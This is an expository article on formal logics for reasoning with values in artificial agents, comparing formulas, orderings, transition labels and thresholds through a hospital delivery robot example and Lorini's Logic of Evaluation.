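# Logics for reasoning with values in artificial agents: modal, preference and possibilistic approaches

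## Values, preferences and goals in a form a machine can reason with

Logics for reasoning with values are formal languages in which a designer can state what an artificial agent should count as good or bad, with rules for working out what this implies for its choices. An agent here is any program or robot that picks its own actions. The languages come from several traditions. Modal logic adds operators such as "the agent knows that" to ordinary logic, preference logic has formulas that compare one state of affairs with another, and possibilistic logic attaches a degree of certainty or priority to each formula. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, class logic-based work of this kind as top-down, because people state the values and the program reasons from them. In bottom-up methods, a system learns the desired behaviour from data, and its reasoning stays implicit.

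### The blocked robot

A robot carrying blood through a hospital finds people standing in its way. It can ask them to move and wait until they do, which makes it late, or it can sound an air-horn, which clears the corridor at once but annoys people and is dangerous near an operating theatre. The case comes from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022). In a slightly adapted version, the robot has three values: safety, courtesy and punctuality. Safety always ranks first. Courtesy comes next on a routine delivery, but punctuality outranks it when the delivery is urgent, such as blood for an operation already under way.

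| Delivery | Place | Values satisfied by asking | Values satisfied by the horn | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Far from theatre | safety, courtesy | safety, punctuality | ask |
| Urgent | Far from theatre | safety, courtesy | safety, punctuality | horn |
| Routine | Near theatre | safety, courtesy | punctuality | ask |
| Urgent | Near theatre | safety, courtesy | punctuality | ask |

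The robot cannot satisfy all three values in any of the four situations. Morgan and Wyner (2026), in *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, call this kind of value conflict a moral conflict and trace it to the lack of any single action that respects all the agent's values. The robot resolves the conflict using the ranking and lexicographic comparison, the way a dictionary orders words. It compares the options on the top value and considers the next value only if they tie. Far from the theatre, both options are safe, so the robot chooses by the second value, and which value ranks second depends on how urgent the delivery is. Near the theatre, using the horn is unsafe, so the robot rejects it without considering the lower values.

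In the original, Grandi and colleagues give their robot only two ranked values, never to do anything dangerous and never to annoy anyone, and treat arriving on time as a desire. A number called the degree of morality sets where desires come in the ranking. At degree 3 they come last, and the robot asks. At degree 2 they come between safety and courtesy, and the robot sounds the horn unless it is near the theatre. These verdicts match the table, but the reading is a little odd, since a robot hurrying blood to a patient on the operating table counts as less moral than one on a routine errand. Treating punctuality as a value avoids this, because urgency can then change the order of the values without changing the robot's commitment to them.

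### Value, preference, goal, desire and norm

The call for papers of VPR 2026, a symposium on values and preferences in reasoning at the University of Sussex in July 2026, defines values as "abstract principles that guide behaviour", such as equality, autonomy and fairness. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers and found that many use the term without defining it, but that the same phrase is the consensus among those that do define it. This definition is loose for a machine, since a speed limit also guides behaviour. A tighter definition is that a value is a standard by which an agent judges states or actions good or bad.

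The standard need not be moral. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, gathered what psychologists and sociologists have written about human values. On their account, values hold across situations, change slowly and are ranked by importance. They reserve "moral value" for standards of right and wrong conduct, especially towards other people, and mention punctuality among the values of etiquette and accepted ways of doing things. So the robot's three values include both moral and non-moral standards, which is normal in this literature. Grandi and colleagues, for example, put "do not harm humans" and "do not leave doors open" in one set.

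A preference ranks one state, proposition or action as at least as good as another. The symposium defines it slightly differently, as a mechanism for determining which of several choices is "more important", and so conflates two orderings that a designer has to keep apart. An ordering of values, such as "courtesy outranks punctuality", is usually called a priority, while "asking is at least as good as sounding the horn" orders actions and is a preference. The preference follows from the priority and the facts about the corridor. Morgan and Wyner report that the literature is unclear on how the two relate. In their example, someone who prefers apples to oranges gives taste as the reason, and taste is the value that explains the preference. Lorini (2021), in *A Logic of Evaluation*, also derives preferences from values. An agent evaluates situations in the light of its values and knowledge,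 then uses the resulting preference ordering to make its decision.

A goal is a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about, such as the robot being at its destination. Morgan and Wyner report a finer classification by Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, two researchers on computational argument, who sort goals by what they do to the truth of a proposition. An achievement goal makes a false proposition true (the robot arrives), a remedy goal makes a true one false (the corridor stops being blocked), a maintenance goal keeps a true one true, and an avoidance goal keeps a false one false. Avoidance goals are very close to values. "Nothing dangerous ever happens" could be an avoidance goal or the value of safety, and in the language of Grandi and colleagues both would be the same formula. The robot uses the two differently. It pursues the goal and can be finished with it, but it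 uses the value to grade every option, including options that reach the goal equally well.

An agent can also act without an explicit goal, by taking whichever action best suits its values at each step. It may end up in a good state without ever having represented that state. Morgan and Wyner point out that an agent with an explicit goal, by contrast, can plan ahead and accept a worse step now for a better result later.

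The symposium's call does not define desires or norms. A desire is a motivation of the agent's own that may compete with its values. Lorini, following work in philosophy and economics, traces a rational agent's goals to two sources. One is desires or bodily needs, and the other is moral values and norms. A robot has no bodily needs, so in practice its desires are whatever task or convenience the designer has given it. If punctuality is treated as a value, saving battery charge could reasonably serve as the desire.

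A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, such as "no horns inside the hospital". Norms are easier to check than values but much more brittle. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2016), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, describe two common ways to build norms into agents: remove the forbidden actions altogether, or supply rules that the agent must follow. They reject both because an agent must be able to break a norm in situations nobody expected. An agent that holds only the rule against horns has no basis for deciding when to make an exception. If it also holds the values that the rule serves, it can at least work out that sounding a horn for an urgent delivery far from the theatre puts nobody at risk, but the rule then no longer guarantees silence.

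### Reasoning with, about and through values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, repeat a common demand in this field that agents be able to "reason with and about values". The phrase has no fixed technical meaning. As a working distinction, it helps to define "with" and "about" separately and to add a third preposition.

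An agent reasons with values when it uses them as criteria for choosing. The robot does this when it compares asking with sounding the horn, first on safety and then on courtesy or punctuality. It takes the values themselves as given.

Reasoning about values treats the values themselves as the subject, including whose they are. The hospital, the surgeon and the visitors in the corridor may rank courtesy and speed differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues studied such differences using 388 rail travellers' stated choices between train trips. Their method learns what counts as being in line with each value (time, cost, comfort) and groups people by how they weight the values. With a limit of three groups, it found one of about 262 people who cared mostly about comfort, one of about 88 who put time first, and one of about 38 who put cost first. The three weightings together reproduced about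 85% of the stated preferences. Business trips made up 23% of the group that put time first, compared with 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips made up 16% of the group that put cost first, compared with 8%. Some of the apparent differences between people may therefore come from the purpose of their trips, much as the robot's ranking depends on the delivery.

Grandi and colleagues distinguish three sources of conflict between values: the starting situation, the available actions whatever the situation, and the values alone. The robot's conflict arises from the situation, because in a clear corridor it moves on and satisfies all three values. The hospital could therefore reduce the conflict by scheduling deliveries at quieter hours, which would not help if the values contradicted each other. According to Boissier and colleagues, people also reorder at least some of their key values as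 situations change, and an agent that serves people has to adjust to the new order.

Reasoning through values happens earlier, when values determine what the agent attends to or accepts. In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024), each agent assigns every value a weight, which acts as a threshold, and assigns every proposition a weight with respect to each value. The agent accepts the propositions that meet every threshold and tries to make them true by acting. In the paper's example, the agent requires at least 1 on value Q and at least 2 on value P, so a proposition scoring 2 on Q and 1 on P fails, while one scoring 1 on Q and 3 on P passes. In law, *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon, 2024) starts from split decisions, where judges disagree over the outcome or the reasons for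 it, and argues that values determine which arguments a judge can construct as well as which ones the judge accepts.

This third use needs care because Wyner and colleagues' filter, which draws on research on motivated reasoning, does not test whether a proposition is true. That is harmless when the robot filters what it wants to bring about, but if it filters its beliefs, it could reject the unwelcome fact that the theatre is just round the corner.

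### The logic that the rest requires

An atomic proposition is a statement that the logic does not break down further. The robot needs about six: ask, horn, theatre (it is near the theatre), delayed, annoyed and dangerous. A formula is an atomic proposition, or something built from such propositions with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then). For example, the formula (horn ∧ theatre) → dangerous means that sounding the horn near the theatre is dangerous.

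A possible world is a complete way things could be, fixing which propositions are true. Six atomic propositions give 2⁶ = 64 worlds and twenty give more than a million, so programs try to avoid listing them. In propositional logic, a model of a formula is a world in which the formula is true, while in modal logics a model is a structure of worlds with relations between them.

A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every world where all the premises are true. "Horn", "theatre" and the formula above entail "dangerous", because there is no world where all three are true and "dangerous" is false. This kind of inference is deductive, so true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Inductive inference goes from cases to a rule. If the horn annoyed people on forty deliveries, the robot may conclude that the horn annoys people, but the rule can fail on the forty-first delivery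 if the corridor is full of visitors wearing headphones.

Comparisons need an ordering. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A". The relation ≼ is a preorder if it is reflexive (A ≼ A for every A) and transitive (if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C). One simple way to get a preorder from values is inclusion comparison:

A ≼ B if and only if B satisfies every value that A satisfies.

A preorder may leave two options incomparable, meaning neither is at least as good as the other. Indifference means each is at least as good as the other. Inclusion makes asking and the horn incomparable in all four rows of the table, even near the theatre, because the horn satisfies punctuality and asking does not. Without priorities, the comparison therefore cannot rule out even the dangerous option. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues require a weak order, which is a preorder that leaves no pair incomparable. They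 obtain it by giving each value a numerical weight and adding up the scores. The robot could then compare any two options, but someone would first have to decide how much weight to give courtesy relative to punctuality.

The satisfiability problem is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in at least one model. A value conflict is a case where the answer is no. Take this formula:

(ask ∨ horn) ∧ (ask → delayed) ∧ (horn → annoyed) ∧ ¬delayed ∧ ¬annoyed

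The first three parts describe the corridor, and the last two state punctuality and courtesy. The robot must either use the horn, which would annoy someone, or ask, which would make it late, so no world satisfies all five parts. Entailment can also be checked as a satisfiability problem, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises together with the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable. The same solver can therefore handle both.

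How long such a solver may need is a matter of complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources required as the input grows:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time; these are the tractable ones.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm can check in polynomial time, given a suitable piece of evidence such as a satisfying world.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
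- EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time exponential in some polynomial of the input size.

Each class contains the one before it, and P is known to be strictly smaller than EXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Satisfiability for the simple logic above is NP-complete, and reasoning in more expressive languages usually takes more computation.

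### Why designers want explicit values

A system can behave in line with a value that it does not represent. Morgan and Wyner cite a program for allocating school places whose designers wanted to improve educational equality. The program contains conditions that its designers expect to bring equality about, such as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability, but no formula for equality itself. This can work well. But if an outcome looks unfair, the program contains nothing to compare it with, and someone has to ask the designers what they meant.

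Explicit values make the decision traceable. Grandi and colleagues observe that when values are ranked, one value or set of values always accounts for the choice between two plans, so an explanation can be short. On a routine delivery, for example, the robot waited because both options were safe and courtesy, the next value in the ranking, favoured waiting. Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, bases a research programme on this idea, in which engineers represent human values with a formal semantics, align agents' behaviour with those values, and use them to explain that behaviour.

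A designer can also check properties before the robot leaves the store room. If safety is ranked first, the robot never sounds the horn near the theatre, however the other two values are ordered, and this can be proved in one line. Grandi and colleagues use this kind of check to recommend allowing only degrees 2 and 3 of their morality scale, because at degree 1 the robot's desires would outrank safety. This safety guarantee is limited to the model, which treats sounding the horn as dangerous only near the theatre, so it does not cover a frail patient startled in another corridor. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard hand-written value models as prone to this kind of misspecification, so they learn the models from people's choices. Morgan and Wyner found that authors most often reported complexity as a limitation, followed by doubts about whether a framework would work beyond its own example.

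The research community is small and largely European. Groups in Toulouse, Madrid, Swansea, Amsterdam and Liverpool recur, along with the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute of the Spanish research council. Of the 57 papers that Morgan and Wyner reviewed, Bench-Capon and Tomasz Zurek each wrote or co-wrote eight. Sixteen came from a single workshop, Value Engineering in AI (VALE), but the reviewers had searched that workshop directly, so this share overstates its weight. VALE met in Kraków in 2023, held a second edition in 2024, and met in Bologna in 2025 and Bremen in 2026. The first call for papers paired values with norms in five of its ten topics and called for software that would implement values through norms. The 2026 call drops norms from its topics and adds generative AI, robots and user participation in design.

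In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) object that earlier work in their field treated values as labels attached to actions or states, when they should be integral to an agent's reasoning. "Safety" in the table of the robot's four deliveries is such a label, because a program could replace it with "v1" throughout and reach the same verdicts.

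## Choosing what a value is in the formal language

A designer who wants to rank safety above courtesy must first choose how the formal language represents each value. Morgan and Wyner sorted the papers in their 2025 review by this choice. Four papers leave values implicit in the program's behaviour, 36 treat them as objects or states that the program refers to, 12 use functions that return a number, and four use plain numbers. A few papers fall into more than one group. An object called "safety" affects the agent's reasoning only if it is linked to what happens in the agent's environment. The four main ways to make this link are to treat a value as a formula that the agent wants to be true, an ordering of outcomes, a label on actions, or a threshold that propositions must meet.

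These options differ in whether they allow two agents to share a value but disagree about what realises it. For example, a nurse and a visitor may both care about courtesy, but the nurse takes it to mean that nobody gets annoyed, while the visitor takes it to mean that the robot asks before making anyone move. The options also differ in whether they allow an agent to meet a value by degree, so that arriving ten minutes late is worse than arriving two minutes late.

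### Values as formulas

The simplest option is to represent each value as a proposition that the agent holds valuable. For example, safety is ¬dangerous, courtesy is ¬annoyed and punctuality is ¬delayed. An action satisfies a value if the value's formula is true in the world the action leads to. Grandi and colleagues define their robot's values this way, and some modal logics add an operator V that marks the formulas the agent values.

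The usual tools of logic then apply. A solver can check whether the values conflict, and comparing the options by inclusion gives a first ordering. Three short formulas are enough no matter how many worlds there are, and an engineer can read them and object to them.

One drawback of using a formula as a value is that it is either true or false, so a delivery two minutes late violates ¬delayed just as much as one two hours late. Another is that the formula is both the value's name and its whole meaning. If courtesy is ¬annoyed for the nurse and "ask" for the visitor, the language doesn't record that these are competing definitions of the same value. A designer can fix the second problem by adding an atomic proposition, "courteous", and giving each person a definition of it. The nurse then holds courteous ↔ ¬annoyed, the visitor holds courteous ↔ ask, and they can argue about the definitions.

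### Values as orderings of outcomes

Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues (2009) define values as preferences because values are abstract and open to many interpretations, so whether something promotes a value is debatable. Their *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* develops the idea using "perspectives". A perspective p is a preorder ≤ₚ over outcomes, where ω₁ ≤ₚ ω₂ means that outcome ω₂ is at least as good as ω₁ from that perspective. Safety, for example, is the perspective that orders outcomes by how safe they are. An agent's overall preferences are also a perspective.

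Few people could say directly how every pair of outcomes compares on something as vague as fun. The agent therefore breaks a perspective into narrower ones until each depends on a single attribute that someone can look up. In the paper's example, two house buyers both want fun. For one, fun means a central neighbourhood with friends and restaurants nearby, and for the other it means being close to nature. Both judge fun by the same attribute, the neighbourhood, but they rank neighbourhoods differently.

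Two kinds of rule connect the levels. The step from an attribute to an ordering is strict. If village houses are quieter than downtown ones, a house in a village is better from the perspective of quietness. The step from a narrow perspective to a broader one is defeasible, meaning it gives a reason that other reasons can override. Being quieter is a reason to think a house more comfortable, but size counts too. In the robot's case, courtesy might depend negatively on how many people get annoyed and positively on whether the robot asked first. A ward sister could then point out that the designer left out the effect on patients trying to sleep.

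Van der Weide and colleagues contrast this with work by Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney, which assumes a function saying what promotes a value. The function takes a starting state, a resulting state and a value, and returns + (promoted), − (demoted) or 0 (neutral). With n states and m values, someone has to fill in m × n² entries. The robot's 64 worlds and three values require 12,288 entries, many of them for transitions that could never happen. A more serious complaint is that agents can't explain their judgments. If two agents disagree about whether an action promotes fun, each can only report what its function returns. An ordering avoids both problems, because the function can be derived from it. A transition promotes a value if it leads to a better outcome from that perspective, demotes it if it leads to a worse one, and is neutral if the two are equivalent. If the outcomes are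 incomparable, the function returns no result.

Orderings have a weakness too, because they don't represent distances between attribute values. A buyer who ranks cost above centrality will choose a house in the suburbs over one downtown to save a single dollar. By the same reasoning, a robot on an urgent delivery would sound the horn to arrive one second sooner. Van der Weide and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding distances, but leave that to future work.

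An ordering also has no threshold above which an outcome is acceptable. If both available outcomes are dangerous, one may still rank higher on safety, and the ordering does not show that it is unsafe. The paper deals with this by adding goals that mark some attribute values as satisfactory, such as a floor area of at least 60 square metres. How an agent should justify that threshold remains open.

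### Values as labels on transitions

Sometimes the way an agent reaches a state matters more than the state. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, illustrate this with two colleagues, Trevor and Katie, who have to travel from Liverpool to Paris for a conference. Each can take the train, which is more comfortable, or the plane, which is faster. All four combinations end with both people in Paris, so values that judged only the final state would give no reason to prefer one combination over another.

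The solution is to attach values to the transitions. The underlying structure, an action-based alternating transition system, consists of states, agents and joint actions that lead from one state to another. If Trevor flies and Katie takes the train, the transition is labelled "promotes Trevor's speed" and "promotes Katie's comfort". An agent can then justify an action using a fixed pattern: in circumstances R, do A to reach circumstances S, which will realise goal G and promote value V. For example, the robot can argue that when the corridor is blocked, it should sound the horn to clear it, which will get the blood there on time and promote punctuality. Separating G from V makes some agreements easier, since two people can support the same action for the sake of different values.

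The robot's actions are easy to label with the values they promote and demote. Asking promotes courtesy and demotes punctuality. Sounding the horn does the reverse, and near the theatre it also demotes safety. Value-based argumentation settles conflicts between arguments by ranking the values they promote, and it can take those values from labels like these. Luo, Liao and Gabbay's *Value-Based Practical Reasoning* applies the same idea to plans, in which each action may promote some values and demote others.

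The Paris example depends on states that leave out the journey, so it is less decisive than it looks. Van der Weide and colleagues point out that an outcome can include how pleasant the action was and the whole history before it. Once "annoyed" is part of the robot's state, asking and using the horn lead to different states, and an ordering of states can rank them differently. Labels are then mainly a convenience for designers who want to keep their states small.

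Wyner and colleagues raise two objections to the labels. First, a label applies to a transition between whole states, so it is unclear which of the changed propositions promoted the value. Second, a label shows only a direction. One beer may promote happiness, but eight lead to a hangover, and the label cannot mark the point at which the drinker has had enough. An extended version adds "maximisers" and "satisficers" to handle this, but Wyner and colleagues consider it very complex.

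Labels can also hide an existing bad state. Suppose the people in the corridor are annoyed before the robot arrives. If the designer derives the labels by comparing the states before and after, the horn gets a 0 for courtesy because it makes things no worse. With a formula, the result would still be a violation.

One way to add degrees is to store a running level for each value. *A Value-based Trust Assessment Model for Multi-agent Systems* (2019) gives every value a "value state", which holds its current level of satisfaction. Donating money raises the donor's level for generosity, and pollution lowers the level for the environment in any agent that values it, whoever caused the pollution. A level also decays if nobody advances the value for a while. This decay makes sense for generosity but less for courtesy, since a robot's courtesy level would fall overnight while it was alone in the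 store room.

Two papers also answer the complaint that the labels are not open to discussion. Verheij (2013), in *Arguments about Values*, models value-based argumentation in a logic called DefLog, where agents can argue about whether accepting an argument promotes or demotes a value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2016), in *States, goals and values*, extend their transition systems to represent goals properly and to record differences between agents explicitly. The complaint is therefore fair against a bare table of labels, but a designer can add the missing discussion.

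### Values as thresholds on propositions

Value-based Formal Reasoning attaches values to individual propositions. Reasoning through values uses it as a filter, so that an agent accepts only the propositions that meet its threshold on every value. *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (Zurek and Wyner, 2022) sets out an early version, and Wyner and colleagues later used the method to choose actions.

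The designer first fixes a scale, such as 0 to 3, and adds a symbol "?" for weights that do not apply. The agent's thresholds make up its value profile, and Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, call each of them a limit. Once an agent α has scored every proposition on every value, the set it accepts is:

Accepted(α) = {p : for every value v, score(α, v, p) is not less than limit(α, v)}

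Wyner and colleagues illustrate the limits with coffee. Someone with a low limit on taste drinks good and bad coffee alike, while someone with a high limit sends the bad coffee back. Fewer propositions therefore pass when the weight is higher.

The robot needs two profiles, one for each kind of delivery. On a routine delivery its limits are 3 for safety, 2 for courtesy and 1 for punctuality, and on an urgent one they are 3, 1 and 2. The scores in this table are invented for the example:

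| Proposition | Safety | Courtesy | Punctuality | Routine (limits 3, 2, 1) | Urgent (limits 3, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 3 | 3 | 1 | accept | reject (punctuality) |
| horn, far from theatre | 3 | 1 | 3 | reject (courtesy) | accept |
| horn, near theatre | 0 | 1 | 3 | reject (safety, courtesy) | reject (safety) |

In three of the four situations, the robot accepts only the option that the lexicographic ranking places first. On an urgent delivery near the theatre, it accepts neither option, because asking is too slow and the horn is too dangerous. A robot that acts only on accepted propositions would therefore stand still and leave the blood undelivered. The lexicographic ranking places asking first in this situation because safety is its first criterion.

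The difference arises because the method never compares one value's limit with another's. A limit of 3 for safety and 2 for punctuality makes the robot stricter about safety but doesn't give safety priority, even though Wyner and colleagues describe the weights as degrees of importance. When both options fail, the robot can't use these numbers to decide which failure is worse. The designer also can't make a value important but easy to satisfy, because the same number represents both importance and strictness.

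The symbol "?" creates another risk. Any comparison with it counts as false, so a proposition with an unknown score passes. A designer who forgets to score the horn for safety in effect approves it. For safety at least, it would be wiser to reject a proposition until someone has scored it.

Other systems use similar numbers differently. In *VACS* (2026), a framework for panels of people and AI models that reason together, a value profile is a set of weights that add up to 1. The system sums the weighted scores, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, so a gain on one value can make up for a loss on another. With weights of 0.3 for safety, 0.1 for courtesy and 0.6 for punctuality, the scores in the table give a total of 1.9 for sounding the horn near the theatre and 1.8 for asking, so the robot would sound the horn. The best argument for using thresholds here is that they don't let any gain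 in punctuality make up for a failure on safety.

### Goals, preferences and the root of moral conflict

Wyner and colleagues left open what an agent should do when no action fully suits its values. In their review, which offered no new formalism, Morgan and Wyner identified the links between values, goals and preferences as the main work still to do. They also asked how preferences should adapt to different states, which is done only by hand in the robot's two profiles.

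Morgan and Wyner address the first of these problems in their 2026 paper on moral conflict by adding goals, along with preferences that rank actions with respect to the goal. The agent can then compare actions that a pure filter would only accept or reject. The stranded robot would again choose to ask if its ranking put safety first.

Morgan and Wyner's paper also allows moral conflict within a single agent, whereas in Zurek and Wyner's 2022 account conflict arises between agents whose value profiles differ, even when their arguments do not contradict each other logically. How often an agent faces such a conflict depends on what counts as an action respecting all its values. The robot faces one in all four situations if values are formulas, but only on the urgent delivery near the theatre with the thresholds above. A designer could remove that conflict too by lowering the punctuality threshold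 to 1, without anything changing in the hospital. A robot may therefore face few conflicts only because its thresholds are low.

### Which option to choose

Thresholds handle disagreement well because they separate disagreement about how strict to be from disagreement about what a value means. Wallner and colleagues give an example of the first kind, in which two agents both score a proposition 2 on a certain value, but one requires at least 1 and the other at least 3, so only the first accepts it. The nurse and the visitor disagree about what courtesy is. Both might require at least 2, but the nurse scores asking at 1, since people dislike having to move, and the visitor scores it at 3. Acceptance alone does not reveal such differences, since, as Zurek and Wyner note, two agents can accept exactly the same propositions with different profiles or different scores.

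The approach handles degrees less well. The scores have degrees, but the result is only yes or no, so a proposition that barely passes is as acceptable as one with the highest scores. Wyner and colleagues regard this as a form of satisficing, which means settling for what is good enough.

| A value is | Can agents share it but disagree on what realises it? | Can an agent meet it by degree? | What the robot's designer supplies |
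|---|---|---|---|
| a formula | only with a separate name for the value | no | 3 formulas |
| an ordering of outcomes | yes, and they can give reasons | better or worse, but not by how much | 3 orderings, usually built from attributes |
| a label on transitions | yes, but reasons need an extension | only with a stored level | up to 12,288 labels |
| a threshold on propositions | yes, through different scores | in the scores, but not in the result | 3 limits and 18 scores for each context |

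Formulas are enough for the blocked robot, because the hospital mostly wants to set limits, and a limit can be written as a formula. The other options are also closely related to formulas. A formula is an ordering with two levels, true above false, and "scores at least 3 on safety" is a proposition. If minutes matter, the designer can replace "delayed" with "more than two minutes late", "more than ten minutes late" and so on, which recovers as much of the ordering as the robot needs. Formulas become awkward when there are many cut-offs, or when the people involved cannot agree on what a value means. In those cases it is worth building orderings from attributes.

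### When values filter beliefs

So far the thresholds have only filtered what the robot might do. Value-based Formal Reasoning can also filter the premises that an agent reasons from, which can lead to motivated reasoning. *Motivated Reasoning as Bias* explains that the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished reasoning that aims at an accurate conclusion from reasoning that aims at a particular one. The essay classes the second kind as a bias because it systematically leads away from the truth.

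Zurek and Wyner set out to model motivated reasoning, so the objection would not surprise them. They want to explain how people with the same information select different parts of it, as when two shoppers justify buying different cameras. They leave confirmation bias for later work. A filter that ignores truth is reasonable for predicting how a judge or a shopper will argue, but a robot's beliefs about its location have to be accurate.

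The version by Wallner and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. They build the filter into ASPIC+, a framework for constructing arguments from premises and rules. If an agent rejects a proposition, it removes the proposition from its uncertain premises and adds the negation. Suppose that on an urgent delivery the robot scores "theatre" at 0 for punctuality, because being near the theatre rules out the fast option. That score is below the limit of 2, so the robot drops "theatre" and adds "¬theatre". The rule that sounding the horn near the theatre is dangerous no longer applies, and the robot sounds the horn outside an operating room. This can happen even if every later step is logically valid. People have a similar problem. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan mentions research in which even expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether they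 wanted its conclusion to be true.

Wallner and colleagues do exempt axioms, the premises that the framework treats as certain. They do so because filtering could leave agents with axioms that contradict each other, and ASPIC+ does not allow attacks on axioms. The exemption would protect "theatre" if the designer entered it as an axiom. But a robot usually works out its position from sensors that can be wrong, so "theatre" is an uncertain premise, which the exemption does not cover.

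Bench-Capon and Atkinson use a more direct safeguard, assigning factual arguments to a special value, Truth, which everyone must rank above all other values. If there is a rail strike, Katie cannot take the train to Paris, however much she prefers comfort to speed. This rule would stop the robot from letting punctuality override evidence about the theatre.

Keeping values away from evidence altogether would be too strict. The research project *On the Roles of Values in Expert Reasoning and Testimonies* starts from the view that experts ought to let value judgments affect their actions, and examines where the legitimate role of values ends. One workable rule for the robot is that values may determine how much evidence it needs before it acts, but may not count as evidence themselves. Sounding the horn beside an operating theatre is much worse than waiting in an empty wing, so the robot can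 reasonably assume that the theatre is near until its map and sensors both indicate that it is not.

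## Deriving preferences from values in modal logic

Once the designer has written safety, courtesy and punctuality as formulas, the robot needs a rule that uses them to compare asking with sounding the horn. Following the philosopher G. H. von Wright, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* calls a preference intrinsic if it reflects only the agent's taste and extrinsic if outside reasons justify it. A model of extrinsic preferences has to contain these reasons as well as the preference ordering. In Lorini's Logic of Evaluation (LEV), the reasons are the agent's values.

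### Operators and models

LEV adds three operators to propositional logic. Each carries the name of an agent, which is unnecessary here because there is only one robot.

- Kφ means that the agent knows φ.
- Vφ means that the agent considers φ a valuable state of affairs.
- [≼]φ means that φ is true at every world at least as good as the current one.

The special atomic formula id means that the current world is ideal for the agent. The abbreviation K̂φ means that φ is possible as far as the agent knows, and the abbreviation ⟨≼⟩φ means that φ is true at some world at least as good as the current one.

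In a model, every world belongs to an information set, which contains the worlds the agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ if φ is true in every world in the set. If the robot knows it is near the theatre but has not decided what to do, its information set contains one world where it asks and one where it sounds the horn.

A neighbourhood function lists the propositions that the agent values, each given as the set of worlds where it is true. Vφ holds if the set of worlds in the information set where φ is true is on the list. The list is the same at every world in an information set, so the agent always knows its own values. Inclusion comparison then orders the worlds within each information set, with w ≼ v if and only if v satisfies every value that w satisfies. A world is ideal if it satisfies every value on the list.

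Agents that share a principle can still have different V formulas, much as the nurse and the visitor disagree about what courtesy requires. In Lorini's example, a utilitarian and a follower of John Rawls both condemn unfair acts but define fairness differently.

### What follows from valuing something

An agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. Lorini gives three cases to explain why the value operator lacks this property.

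Vφ and Vψ do not imply V(φ ∧ ψ), because an agent can value two things separately without valuing them together. For example, Mary is planning a party, and her close friends Ann and Bob have just split up. She values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, since leaving out either would be unfair, but she does not value inviting both, because their meeting would embarrass everyone.

A doctor in intensive care values saving one patient and also values saving another. She does not value saving one or the other, because she wants to save both, even if she knows there is only one ventilator. So Vφ and Vψ do not imply V(φ ∨ ψ). Some logics of desire instead treat desiring a disjunction as desiring each part.

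In the third case, Mary thinks schools should reopen during the covid-19 pandemic with masks and social distancing. It does not follow that she thinks they should reopen whether or not these measures are in place, so V(φ ∧ ψ) does not imply Vφ.

The party case is less convincing once the ordering is worked out. If Mary values only inviting Ann and inviting Bob, a party with both guests satisfies all her values and is therefore ideal, whether or not she also values the conjunction. To avoid this, the designer has to add a value that reflects Mary's worry, such as nobody being embarrassed. Inviting Ann alone, inviting Bob alone and inviting both are then mutually incomparable. Adding the disjunction to the doctor's values would not change the ordering either, because saving one patient already ranks above saving neither. Only the school case affects preferences directly. If Mary also valued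 reopening as such, she would prefer reopening without masks to keeping the schools closed, and without that value she is indifferent between them.

V has one closure property. If the agent values φ and knows that φ and ψ are true in exactly the same cases, it also values ψ. Lorini defends this as a standard for a rational agent with unlimited resources. When the robot is far from the theatre, it knows that neither option is dangerous and that the corridor is blocked. Both facts are true throughout its information set, so if it values safety, it also values the corridor being blocked. This does not affect the ordering, because a proposition that is true everywhere cannot favour one option over another. However, a designer cannot assume that every true V formula describes something the robot was built to care about.

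### Ideal worlds and rational choice

Value realism, one of two restrictions on values that Lorini considers, requires each value to be possible as far as the agent knows. A fervent pacifist who knows that human conflict is unavoidable violates it. Without this restriction, an agent can keep a utopian value. That value doesn't change the agent's preferences, because no world the agent considers possible satisfies it, but it leaves the agent with no ideal worlds, since an ideal world must satisfy all of the agent's values.

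Value consistency is stricter and requires at least one world to satisfy all the values together. Near the theatre, the robot's values are realistic because asking achieves safety and courtesy, while using the horn achieves punctuality, but they are not consistent because neither option achieves all three.

To get from preferences to choices, Lorini defines a best alternative as a world in the information set that no other world there beats. Best alternatives that are equally good form one candidate choice. The agent can rationally choose that φ, written Cφ, if φ is true throughout some candidate choice. In the formal language this becomes:

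Cφ = K̂(φ ∧ [≼]φ)

An agent with consistent values has exactly one candidate choice, made up of its ideal worlds. In Lorini's example, two robots cannot reach a battery charger until at least one of them clears an obstacle. Each robot values having a charged battery and not exploiting the other, and letting the other clear the obstacle alone counts as exploitation. If their values are consistent, each can rationally choose to help clear the obstacle and cannot rationally choose to refrain. In any ideal world for robot 1, it has charged its battery, so someone has cleared the obstacle. Robot 1 must have helped, because otherwise it would have exploited robot 2.

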